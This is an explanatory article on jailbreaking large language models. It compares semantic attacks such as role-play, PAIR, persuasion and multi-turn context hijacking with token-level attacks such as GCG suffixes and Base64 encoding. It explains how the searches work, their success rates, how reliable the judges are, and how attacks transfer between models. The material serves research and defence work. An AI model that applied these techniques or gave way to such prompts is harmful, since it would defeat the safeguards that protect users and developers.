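# Semantic and token-level jailbreaks of large language models

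## What separates a semantic jailbreak from a token-level one?

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. Its initial training on a vast body of text gives it general abilities, including the ability to write things its developer would not want it to provide. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the harmful answer anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as an attack by the main user of a system, made through prompts and "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

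An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the probability of a given reply. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also allow the black-box attacker to use a surrogate model that stands in for the target.

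Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The rate means little without the number of tries allowed. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

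### Two classes with mismatched definitions

Jailbreaks are usually divided into two classes, following Chao, Robey and colleagues' 2023 paper *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Prompt-level jailbreaks, which they also call semantic jailbreaks, use "social-engineering-based, semantically meaningful prompts" to draw objectionable content out of a model. Token-level jailbreaks optimise the set of tokens that the model receives. Their example of a token-level attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues that searches for a suffix to append to a harmful request. Their example of a semantic attack is their own method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one model rewrites a prompt until a second model complies.

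Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. One user attempts a semantic jailbreak by claiming to be the proofreader of the new edition and asking the model to check a summary of the last chapter for mistakes. Another user attempts a token-level jailbreak by asking for the ending outright and adding twenty tokens of word fragments and stray punctuation, which a search program picked because they make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

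Chao and colleagues distinguish the two classes mainly to compare their drawbacks. Handwritten semantic jailbreaks take creativity and much human labour, while token-level attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries and often produce text that people cannot interpret. The definitions work well enough for that comparison, but they don't sort attacks cleanly, because a semantic jailbreak is defined by how its text reads and a token-level jailbreak by how somebody found it. A fluent prompt produced by token optimisation therefore meets both definitions, and a request typed in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, meets neither.

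The division is still in use three years later. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) sort attacks by the level at which the attacker constructs the input. They classify both human-written prompts and prompts refined by model-based agents as prompt-level.

### Five levels of language

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) introduced a finer scheme in the same year as the two-way division. It uses linguists' levels of description and sorts jailbreak techniques by the level the attacker manipulates.

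| Level | What the attacker manipulates | Techniques at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic | Script, spelling or encoding | Base64, letter-shift ciphers, digits in place of letters |
| Lexical | Particular words or strings | GCG suffixes |
| Morpho-syntactic | The structure of a sequence of words | An unfinished sentence that the model goes on to complete |
| Semantic | The literal meaning of the text | An instruction to ignore earlier instructions; misleading examples |
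| Pragmatic | What the context conveys beyond the literal meaning | Role-play, pleading, one task disguised as another |

The most important distinction here is between the semantic and the pragmatic level. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions is semantic because it states openly what the user wants. A list of examples with wrong labels does this less directly, by redefining the task through incorrect demonstrations. Role-play and pleading are pragmatic because they work through the situation that the text sets up. The best-known role-play jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), spread on Reddit and asks the model to speak as a character without rules, although the literal meaning of a character description doesn't cancel a safety rule.

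Rao and colleagues class role-play and persuasion as pragmatic techniques, so their "semantic" level leaves out the attacks that most people would name first as semantic jailbreaks. The broader class used by Chao and colleagues covers both the pragmatic and semantic levels. Anyone comparing papers has to check which sense of "semantic" each one uses.

The scheme places GCG suffixes at the lexical level because they depend on particular strings. This is slightly at odds with Rao and colleagues' claim that the five levels are exhaustive, which assumes that the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. GCG needs that access to find a suffix, but anyone can paste the suffix once it is found, so it can go into the table like the other attacks.

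Encoded requests are harder to classify. They look as opaque to a person as a GCG suffix does, but they require no optimisation and work only because the model can recover their meaning. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of an encoded string matters to the attack, but they reserve the semantic label for cases where meaning plays "the most pivotal role".

Later researchers classify encodings in different ways. Xu and colleagues label CipherChat, an attack that uses ciphers, as prompt-level. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that detect jailbreaks and harmful content, groups encodings with adversarial suffixes under "Language & Symbol Obfuscation". Two other taxonomies, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) and *JailBound* (2026), give encodings their own category, which *JailBound* defines as attacks that hide a prompt's meaning from keyword filters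 while the model can still read it. A separate category seems better. Encodings work because the model can read something its safety training did not prepare it for, and putting them in either broad class obscures this.

Real attacks also mix levels. Rao and colleagues allow several labels for one input and give an example that combines an instruction override, a persona and an unfinished sentence.

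### What the 2023 experiment measured

Rao and colleagues used the word "jailbreak" more broadly than most later work. In their set-up, a developer has prompted a model to do one job, and a jailbreak is any malicious text meant to divert the model from that job. If a user of an English-to-Spanish translator asks for Hindi and gets Hindi, the jailbreak has worked.

They wrote 55 jailbreaks by hand for translation, hate-speech classification, summarisation and code generation. They combined 37 of these with 100 different user inputs each, which gave 3,700 prompts to run on every model. The models included several versions of GPT-3, gpt-3.5-turbo, and the open models OPT, BLOOM and FLAN-T5-XXL. The most successful type was role-play such as DAN, which they call "cognitive hacking".

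Because the researchers distrusted their automatic scores, they also had graduate students rate a sample of 800 jailbreak attempts on four models. Two raters judged each attempt independently, and a third settled disagreements. The raters recorded whether the model had at least partly departed from its task and whether the attacker had achieved the attack's goal.

| Model | Left its task | Achieved the attacker's intent |
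|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 27% | 13% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 34% | 20% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 34% | 18% |
| OPT | 58% | 11% |

OPT's results are a reason to read the middle column with caution. OPT left its task most often but did what the attacker wanted least often. Rao and colleagues note that OPT and FLAN sometimes summarised nonexistent articles, which no attack had asked for, so part of the 58% probably reflects a weak model failing to keep track of its task.

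These models date from 2020 to 2023, and an attack counted as successful if it made a model abandon its assigned task. A summariser that produced no output when told to stay silent counted as a success. The percentages are therefore not comparable to later attack success rates, which count harmful content that a model should have refused to write. Role-play's high ranking is more interesting than any single figure, though it too is based on a small, handmade set of attacks.

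Rao and colleagues judged the outputs in two automatic ways. Simple programs checked one property of each output, such as whether a translation was in the right language or a summary was shorter than its source. GPT-4 judged from the whole exchange whether the model had kept to its task. The two methods gave the same verdict in 20,603 of 33,705 cases, or about 61%. This is close to chance, since two methods that labelled independently, with the same overall rates of each verdict, would have agreed in about 51% of cases.

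Both methods made mistakes. A program that checks whether code is well formed will pass a script that prints "nothing", even if the user had asked for something else. GPT-4 would catch that, but it sometimes mistook the attack for the original task and then marked down a model that had rightly ignored the attack. Attacks, especially those that used role-play, also occasionally jailbroke GPT-4 itself. Rao and colleagues call this the "jailbreak paradox": whatever evaluates jailbreaks must itself withstand them, but a judge capable enough to interpret an attack can also be jailbroken by it.

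Later results suggest that the problem is serious but manageable. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 88% of cases, while a small fine-tuned classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. The choice of judge can therefore change a success rate more than the choice of attack does. Xu and colleagues show their judge the original harmful request and the model's reply but not the jailbreak prompt, because the attack may have changed the request beyond recognition. This also keeps most of the attack text away from the judge.

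### A stricter test, and the dispute over PAIR

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, give the most exact definition of a semantic jailbreak. A prompt qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- It is fluent language whose perplexity lies in the range of ordinary text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a reference model, and it is low for everyday prose and high for random strings.
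- It contains no short span of tokens whose removal would neutralise it, because the harmful content is what the prompt as a whole says.

The removal condition should count only spans whose removal leaves the harmful request undisguised, so that the model would refuse it, because deleting the request itself makes any prompt harmless. With this restriction, the test classifies the clear cases well. A GCG suffix fails both conditions, while a long role-play meets both because the persona, the setting and the request run through the whole text.

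The test classifies the middle cases less clearly. An encoded request presumably fails the perplexity condition but has no short removable part. An instruction override is fluent, but it may be a single sentence at the start of a prompt, and deleting that sentence disables the attack. Such an override would not be semantic by this test, although Rao and colleagues treat instruction overrides as a leading example of a semantic technique. Pratap and colleagues' own collection of semantic attacks includes altered instruction prefixes, some of which may fail the removal condition they set.

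Pratap and colleagues class PAIR as a token-level attack, together with GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. They say that all three pack the adversarial content into a compact region, usually a suffix, and produce statistically unusual strings. They cite a finding that nearly 90% of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000, but they cite no such figure for PAIR, and the description doesn't fit it. PAIR's attacker model writes prose, and is instructed to use logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, or role-play. By the two-part test, most of its prompts should count as semantic. Chao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Najmuldeen and Mousavi, and *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) all class such attacks as prompt-level.

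Waibl and colleagues leave freshly generated attacks, such as those from PAIR and GCG, out of their benchmark because each prompt is tied to the model the search ran against. In that respect, PAIR still belongs with GCG rather than with a DAN prompt copied from Reddit.

### Three criteria under two names

The disagreement over PAIR goes away once we distinguish three criteria: how the attack was found, what it looks like, and what makes it work.

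An attacker can find a jailbreak by hand, by a fixed rule such as an encoding, by using a model to rewrite prompts, or by numerical optimisation. The method largely determines what access and effort the attacker needs. The text can range from ordinary prose to strings that no person would write, and its appearance determines whether a filter that looks for strange text has anything to detect. How a jailbreak is found does not determine how it looks, or vice versa. Xu and colleagues classify two optimisation methods, AutoDAN and COLD-Attack, as both token-level and prompt-level, and NIST notes that an attacker can make low perplexity one of the goals of optimisation.

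Why an attack works is harder to observe. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account, which traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first is competing objectives, where an attacker uses a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend further than its safety training does. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the usual explanation for this gap: general abilities come from far more data than safety training uses. NIST classes role-play under competing objectives and encodings under mismatched generalisation.

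| Attack | How the attacker finds it | What it looks like | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN and other role-play | By hand | Prose | Competing objectives |
| PAIR | A model rewrites prompts against a target | Prose | Mostly the same appeals as handwritten attacks |
| GCG | Optimisation with gradients | Unreadable suffix | The effect of exact tokens on the start of the reply |
| Base64 request | A fixed rule | Unreadable string | Meaning that the model recovers; mismatched generalisation |

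PAIR matches GCG in using automatic search, but it matches role-play in the other two columns. Whether a researcher groups it with GCG or with role-play depends on which column they read first. NIST avoids the two-way split by listing optimisation-based, manual and automated model-based attacks, so the same role-play falls into one category if a person wrote it and another if a model did. NIST applies the two failures of safety training only within the manual group.

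Jailbreaks that look different can also have the same aim. Some handwritten jailbreaks tell the model in plain words to open its reply with an agreement, and *Jailbroken* treats these as a case of competing objectives. GCG typically aims for the same opening with a suffix that means nothing to a reader. The two methods seem to work differently inside the model, however. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes dominate the model's processing of the last few tokens before the reply to a degree that is rare among other suffixes.

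A jailbreak prompt can also read as language but work at the token level. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* describes an attack that replaces one or two tokens in meaningful text with unrelated ones. The attack works by changing how the model represents a single harmless token.

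## How does each kind of attack work?

### GCG searches for a suffix

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a suffix, whose tokens a program then replaces one at a time. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used suffixes of 20 tokens. The program doesn't aim at any particular harmful text. It only tries to make the model likely to begin its reply with an agreement that restates the request. For the detective novel, the target opening might be "Sure, here is the ending of the novel". The search minimises a quantity called the loss:

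L = −log p(target opening | request and suffix)

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and p is the product of these probabilities across the opening. If the opening had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, p would be 0.36 and L about 1.02. L falls toward zero as p approaches 1.

Restating the request in the target keeps the reply on topic. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could make it likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead. A complete harmful answer would also be a poor target, because it would fit only one request and many other answers would serve the attacker equally well.

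At each step, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This check is needed because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.

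Much of GCG's strength comes from considering token replacements at all positions at once. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG got Llama-2-7B-Chat to output an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

The suffixes are unreadable because the loss has no term for readability. The search keeps a swap that turns a word into a fragment if the swap lowers the loss, and few combinations of 20 tokens form a sentence. Because the search depends on gradients, an attacker without white-box access must run it on another model and hope that the suffix transfers to the target.

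### Why a few agreeable words are enough

GCG optimises only for the first words of the reply, but the model tends to continue with the rest of the harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) attribute this to safety training that mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to each token of harmful answers to harmful questions, before and after safety training. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

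The researchers also wrote the beginnings of models' replies. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with an apology and a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example replies don't start on a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own replies. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it doesn't learn to recover from one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

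The suffix must do more than produce an affirmative opening, however. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports tests on 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, a small open model. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, almost every jailbreak failed. They repeated the test with the affirmative opening already written into the reply, and for most suffixes the block still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

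One possible explanation is that an adversarial suffix keeps the model's refusal mechanism from detecting that a request is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a pattern of internal activity in Qwen 1.8B Chat that is strong when the model processes a harmful request. An adversarial suffix reduced this activity to roughly the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix left it strong. The test used 128 requests but only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

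### PAIR revises prompts in a loop

PAIR replaces the numerical search with a conversation between models. Chao and colleagues describe a loop of four steps:

1. An attacker model, which knows the harmful objective, proposes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge scores the prompt and the reply.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker model reads the reply and the score and writes a revised prompt.

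The attacker model receives the history of its attempts, but the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. Several of these loops, which Chao and colleagues call streams, run in parallel. Each stream uses only one approach, either role-play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. Role-play streams produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna, an open model. Role-play also ranked high among Rao and colleagues' handmade attacks.

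Chao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Before each new prompt, the attacker model normally writes a short comment on what to improve. Without the comments, success against Google's PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%. Removing the worked examples from the attacker model's instructions lowered success by only two percentage points, although the attack then needed more queries.

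Refinement may matter less to PAIR than its name suggests, and much of the method's success seems to come from starting many separate streams. Against GPT-3.5, the first or second prompt in a stream was the most likely to succeed, further rounds brought diminishing returns, and very long streams became repetitive. The attacker model also doesn't have to be especially capable. Vicuna did better in that role than GPT-3.5, perhaps because it had fewer safeguards.

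### Persuasion and misleading context

PAIR's logical appeals and endorsements are among many persuasion techniques that can be used in jailbreaks. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 such techniques from social science and grouped them into 13 strategies, including appeals to emotion, social norms and evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain harmful request using a given technique. Within ten attempts, the rewrites succeeded for more than 92% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the reply its highest harmfulness score.

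*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that different principles of persuasion work on different models, so attackers probably have to choose a technique that suits the target.

Other attacks use several turns of conversation. In *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a helper model writes a few questions that look harmless individually but move gradually towards the real objective. The target model answers these questions before it receives the harmful request. On 50 harmful requests, the method succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4 and 52% against Llama-2-7B, compared with 62% and 10% for PAIR.

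This context hijacking depends on the target's own answers. When Cheng and colleagues put all the questions into one message without the answers, the attack failed in preliminary tests. It worked when they included the answers, but failed again when the questions were unrelated to the final request. They suggest that models treat their own text as safer than a user's. If so, the attack resembles GCG in that both get the model to continue from its own apparent cooperation, GCG within a single reply and context hijacking over a conversation.

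### How far the two failures of safety training explain this

The best evidence in *Jailbroken* for competing objectives, the conflict between following instructions and staying safe, comes from testing pairs of nearly identical attacks on 32 harmful requests. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic agreement worked on 22% of them, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Rules that told it not to use common refusal phrases worked on 25%, while the opposite rules never worked. The samples are small (22% of 32 is seven requests), but the comparisons isolate the effect of the instruction's content.

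Mismatched generalisation attacks exploit a capability that safety training did not cover. Requests in Base64, with the answer also in Base64, jailbroke GPT-4 34% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower rate had little to do with safer design. Its replies were unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoded text. The strongest attack exploited both failures together and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also combines techniques, using ones that a model can resist individually.

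Competing objectives explain role-play and PAIR well, and Chao and colleagues also invoke the idea. Persuasion fits too, if a good reason strengthens the model's tendency to help. Context hijacking is harder to classify. The conversation may strengthen the model's tendency to continue it, or safety training may have included too few long conversations of this kind. *Jailbroken* left attacks over several rounds as an open question.

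GCG fits the two failure modes in *Jailbroken* least well. *Jailbroken* appeared before GCG, assumed black-box access and described jailbreaks as mostly readable. GCG's affirmative target does exploit competing objectives, since a refusal rarely follows an agreement in ordinary text. The strangeness of its suffix alone can't explain why particular tokens work. A string of fragments lies far outside anything in safety training, which resembles mismatched generalisation, but a random suffix is just as strange and left the internal sign of refusal intact in the Qwen experiment.

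The two failures are better read as reasons why jailbreaks exist than as a way to predict which ones will succeed, because almost any successful attack can be assigned to one or the other after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is also cautious, calling the account a prominent hypothesis and saying that the causes of failure are not sufficiently understood.

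### What the searches cost

In Chao and colleagues' comparison, GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one request. PAIR ran 30 streams of at most three rounds, or 90 queries, and stopped early if it succeeded. (A table in their appendix puts GCG at 5,120 queries, which matches the size of the pool of swaps at a single step but not the length of a full run.)

The ratio of more than 2,800 to one exaggerates the difference in computation. A GCG evaluation only scores a fixed opening, while each PAIR query produces a full reply and also uses the attacker model and the judge. In the first version of the paper, GCG took about 150 minutes on average and PAIR about five, a factor of 30.

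Where an attack runs its queries matters more to an attacker than how many it needs. GCG tests suffixes on the attacker's own copy of a model, so the provider of a commercial chatbot sees nothing until someone submits the finished suffix. PAIR needs few queries, but it sends them all to the target, where the provider can record every one, including the failures.

### Success rates, and what the judge does to them

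The figures for PAIR and GCG changed considerably between the 2023 version of Chao and colleagues' paper and the 2024 version.

| Target | PAIR, 2023 | PAIR, 2024 | GCG, 2023 | GCG, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 88% | 98% | 56% |
| Llama-2 | 10% | 4% | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | about 50% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 62% | about 50% | n/a | n/a |
| Claude-2 | 6% | 0% | n/a | n/a |

GCG has no direct results on the last three models because it needs their weights.

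The decline can't be confidently attributed to progress in safety or to a stricter judge, because several things changed between the two tests. The earlier test used 50 requests from AdvBench, and the later one used 100 from JailbreakBench. The attacker model changed from Vicuna to Mixtral. The number of streams rose from 20 to 30, which should have helped PAIR. The first judge was GPT-4, which had to score a reply ten out of ten for it to count as a jailbreak. The second was Llama Guard, an open model made for classifying unsafe content.

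The full results of Chao and colleagues' comparison with human experts suggest how much that last change could matter. A false positive here is a reply that the judge counted as a jailbreak but the experts did not, and a false negative is a jailbreak that the judge missed.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a trojan detection competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
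| Keyword rule from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small fine-tuned classifier (BERT) | 66% | 4% | 74% |

These rates imply that the experts counted 43 of the 100 replies as jailbreaks, while GPT-4 would have counted 49 and Llama Guard 27. Switching from GPT-4 to Llama Guard would nearly halve the measured success rate.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely raises a false alarm, which is a sensible priority for PAIR. The loop stops at the first reply that the judge labels a jailbreak, so a false positive counts as a success. After a false negative, the search continues and a later prompt may still succeed. But Llama Guard misses 47% of jailbreaks, so the 2024 figures are probably somewhat too low.

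All of these targets are now old. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested many of the same methods on two OpenAI models from 2025. On GPT-4.1, plain harmful requests with no attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 41% for PAIR and 31% for GCG suffixes made on other models. Persuasive rewrites did no better than plain requests, also at 16%, and a collection of jailbreaks written by people did worse, at 4%. The human-written prompts may have become familiar enough to trigger refusals by themselves.

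Every one of these methods scored zero on GPT-5, though software around the model may partly explain this. Lian and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, and they report that in many of their own attempts the model began a harmful answer before a separate filter blocked the output. The zeros are therefore results for the complete service, which is what a real attacker would face, and are weaker evidence of whether the model's training has improved. They also don't cover attacks tuned to that service or the models of 2026.

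### Attacks that blur the line

Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, combined a GCG suffix with PAIR's prose and achieved a 91.6% success rate on Llama-3, compared with 58.4% for PAIR alone. Lian and colleagues' attack optimises tokens towards fluent text, and its stronger variant succeeded on GPT-5 in 18.67% of cases. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, describes an attack that changes only how the request is divided into tokens, so a person reading it sees the original harmful request with nothing added.

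## Does a jailbreak made for one model work on another?

A jailbreak can transfer in two ways. A suffix found for one request may work on other requests to the same model, which Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call intra-model transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. A jailbreak found on one model may also work on another, which they call inter-model transfer. In the detective-novel example, the suffix transfers between requests if it also gets the model to reveal the ending of a second novel, and between models if it gets another company's chatbot to reveal the first ending.

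Transfer matters most for GCG and other attacks that need white-box access. Without transfer, GCG would threaten only models whose weights the attacker already has, and anyone with the weights can weaken the safety training directly with a little further training. PAIR gains less from transfer because it can query a closed model. The main benefit for PAIR is that developing a jailbreak on another model draws less attention from the target's company. In a talk on transfer, Angell (2026) mentions jailbreak researchers who received emails from AI companies asking what they were trying to do.

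### The first transferable suffixes

Zou and colleagues wanted a single suffix that would work on many requests and models, so they optimised for several at once. Their program keeps the token swap that gives the lowest total loss over a set of requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The source models were two sizes of Vicuna and, in some runs, a third open model, Guanaco.

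These suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been so much easier to jailbreak because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

The figures are probably too high. They are the best results, as "up to" indicates, and they were scored with the keyword rule, which had the most false positives in Chao and colleagues' comparison.

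### GCG and PAIR compared

Chao and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Each percentage below is a share of the prompts that had worked on the source model.

| Attack | Source | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | n/a | 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | n/a | 1% | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
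| PAIR | GPT-4 | 71% | 2% | 65% | n/a | 2% | 0% | 44% |

Chao and colleagues say that PAIR's stronger transfer is "largely attributable to the human-interpretable nature of its attacks". The idea is that models trained on similar text are vulnerable to the same meanings. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini fit this explanation, but those for GPT-3.5 do not. GCG did slightly better than PAIR on GPT-3.5, although its unreadable suffix should have done badly there too if jailbreaks transferred because of their meaning.

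The five-point difference on GPT-3.5 is too small to show that GCG's jailbreaks transfer better than PAIR's. GCG had also succeeded on fewer of the original 100 requests on Vicuna, 56 to PAIR's 88, so its transferred jailbreaks worked for about 32 requests and PAIR's for about 46. Still, GCG's suffixes transferred far better to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4 or Gemini, and Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs explains that better than readability does.

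The columns for Llama-2 and Claude provide little evidence about transfer because PAIR rarely succeeded on these models even when it attacked them directly. Where direct attacks worked, they succeeded more often than transferred ones. PAIR reached a 73% success rate on Gemini when it queried the model directly.

GCG's 4% success rate on GPT-4 is far below the 2023 result. Chao and colleagues optimised each suffix for one request on one model, used a stricter judge, and tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. By then OpenAI had known about the attack for months, because Zou and colleagues had warned the company before publishing.

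### Suffixes among 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) retested the 2023 method of optimising a suffix on several models together. They used three of the original sets of source models, made three suffixes with each set, and tested them on 13 open models. They measured the increase in harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard, over the same requests without a suffix.

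Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, which suggests that optimising on a single model was not the main reason for the low GPT-4 figure in Chao and colleagues' test.

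The three most resistant families had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons or scores of its replies. These models were hard to break even when the search ran on them directly. On Llama-2-13B, for example, the average rise was four percentage points.

Models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on example replies were much easier to jailbreak, though they could look just as safe on plain requests. Meade and colleagues built one by training a base model on Llama-2's replies. Across five safety benchmarks, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, compared with 0% for Llama-2. But GCG generally needed fewer steps against fine-tuned models and succeeded more often. Most of the suffixes it found also worked on new kinds of harmful request.

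The type of training can't fully explain the gap. Suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 even though it also went through preference optimisation, and OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted some suffixes without that training. With only three resistant model families, the gap could also reflect how much effort their developers put into safety.

GCG's results also vary a lot from run to run. Two of three suffixes optimised jointly on the two Llama-2 models got no harmful answers from either. Reporting the best suffix therefore gives a fair idea of what a persistent attacker might find, but overstates how well a typical run works.

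### What the transferable suffixes have in common

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict which suffixes transfer, mainly using the refusal direction. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The refusal direction is the average of the activations at a chosen layer for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones.

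A suffix can then be scored by how far it moves a request away from refusal:

push = (a_request · v) − (a_request+suffix · v)

Here v is the refusal direction, and each a holds the activations at the end of the user's message, with or without the suffix. The dot product measures how far the activations lie along v, so a large push means the suffix has removed much of the internal sign of refusal.

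For each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B), the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 tests per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. With the other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other models. Similarity between the old request and the new one mattered much less. It explained at most 5% of the variation in success, while the statistical model that included push explained 19% to 69%.

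This explanation is incomplete. Push measures how far a suffix removes the internal sign of refusal, which is most of what a jailbreak must do, so it is close to a measure of success itself. It doesn't explain why a particular string of tokens has that effect on a model it was not made for. When Ball and colleagues rewarded push during the search on Llama-3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (1.4% to 2.1%), which supports a modest causal role.

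The study's evidence on transfer between models comes from a single pair, Llama-3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama-3.2. A suffix's push predicted whether it would transfer from Llama-3.2 to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama-3.2 to tell whether push predicted success in that direction.

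Semantic and token-level jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) compares different types of jailbreak and reports that effective ones noticeably reduce how harmful the prompt appears in the model's internal activity. If prose and suffixes both work this way, a jailbreak does not have to be readable to transfer between models.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

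*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied a much wider range of attacks. It applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and tried all 10,329 resulting prompts on 20 open models, sampling ten replies to each prompt from each model. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters and formed 380 pairs of source and target.

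The researchers measured a jailbreak's strength by its average harmfulness score over the ten replies. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly to it, and calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped.

The stronger a jailbreak was on the source model, the more likely it was to work on the target, and this prediction was more accurate when the models were similar. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

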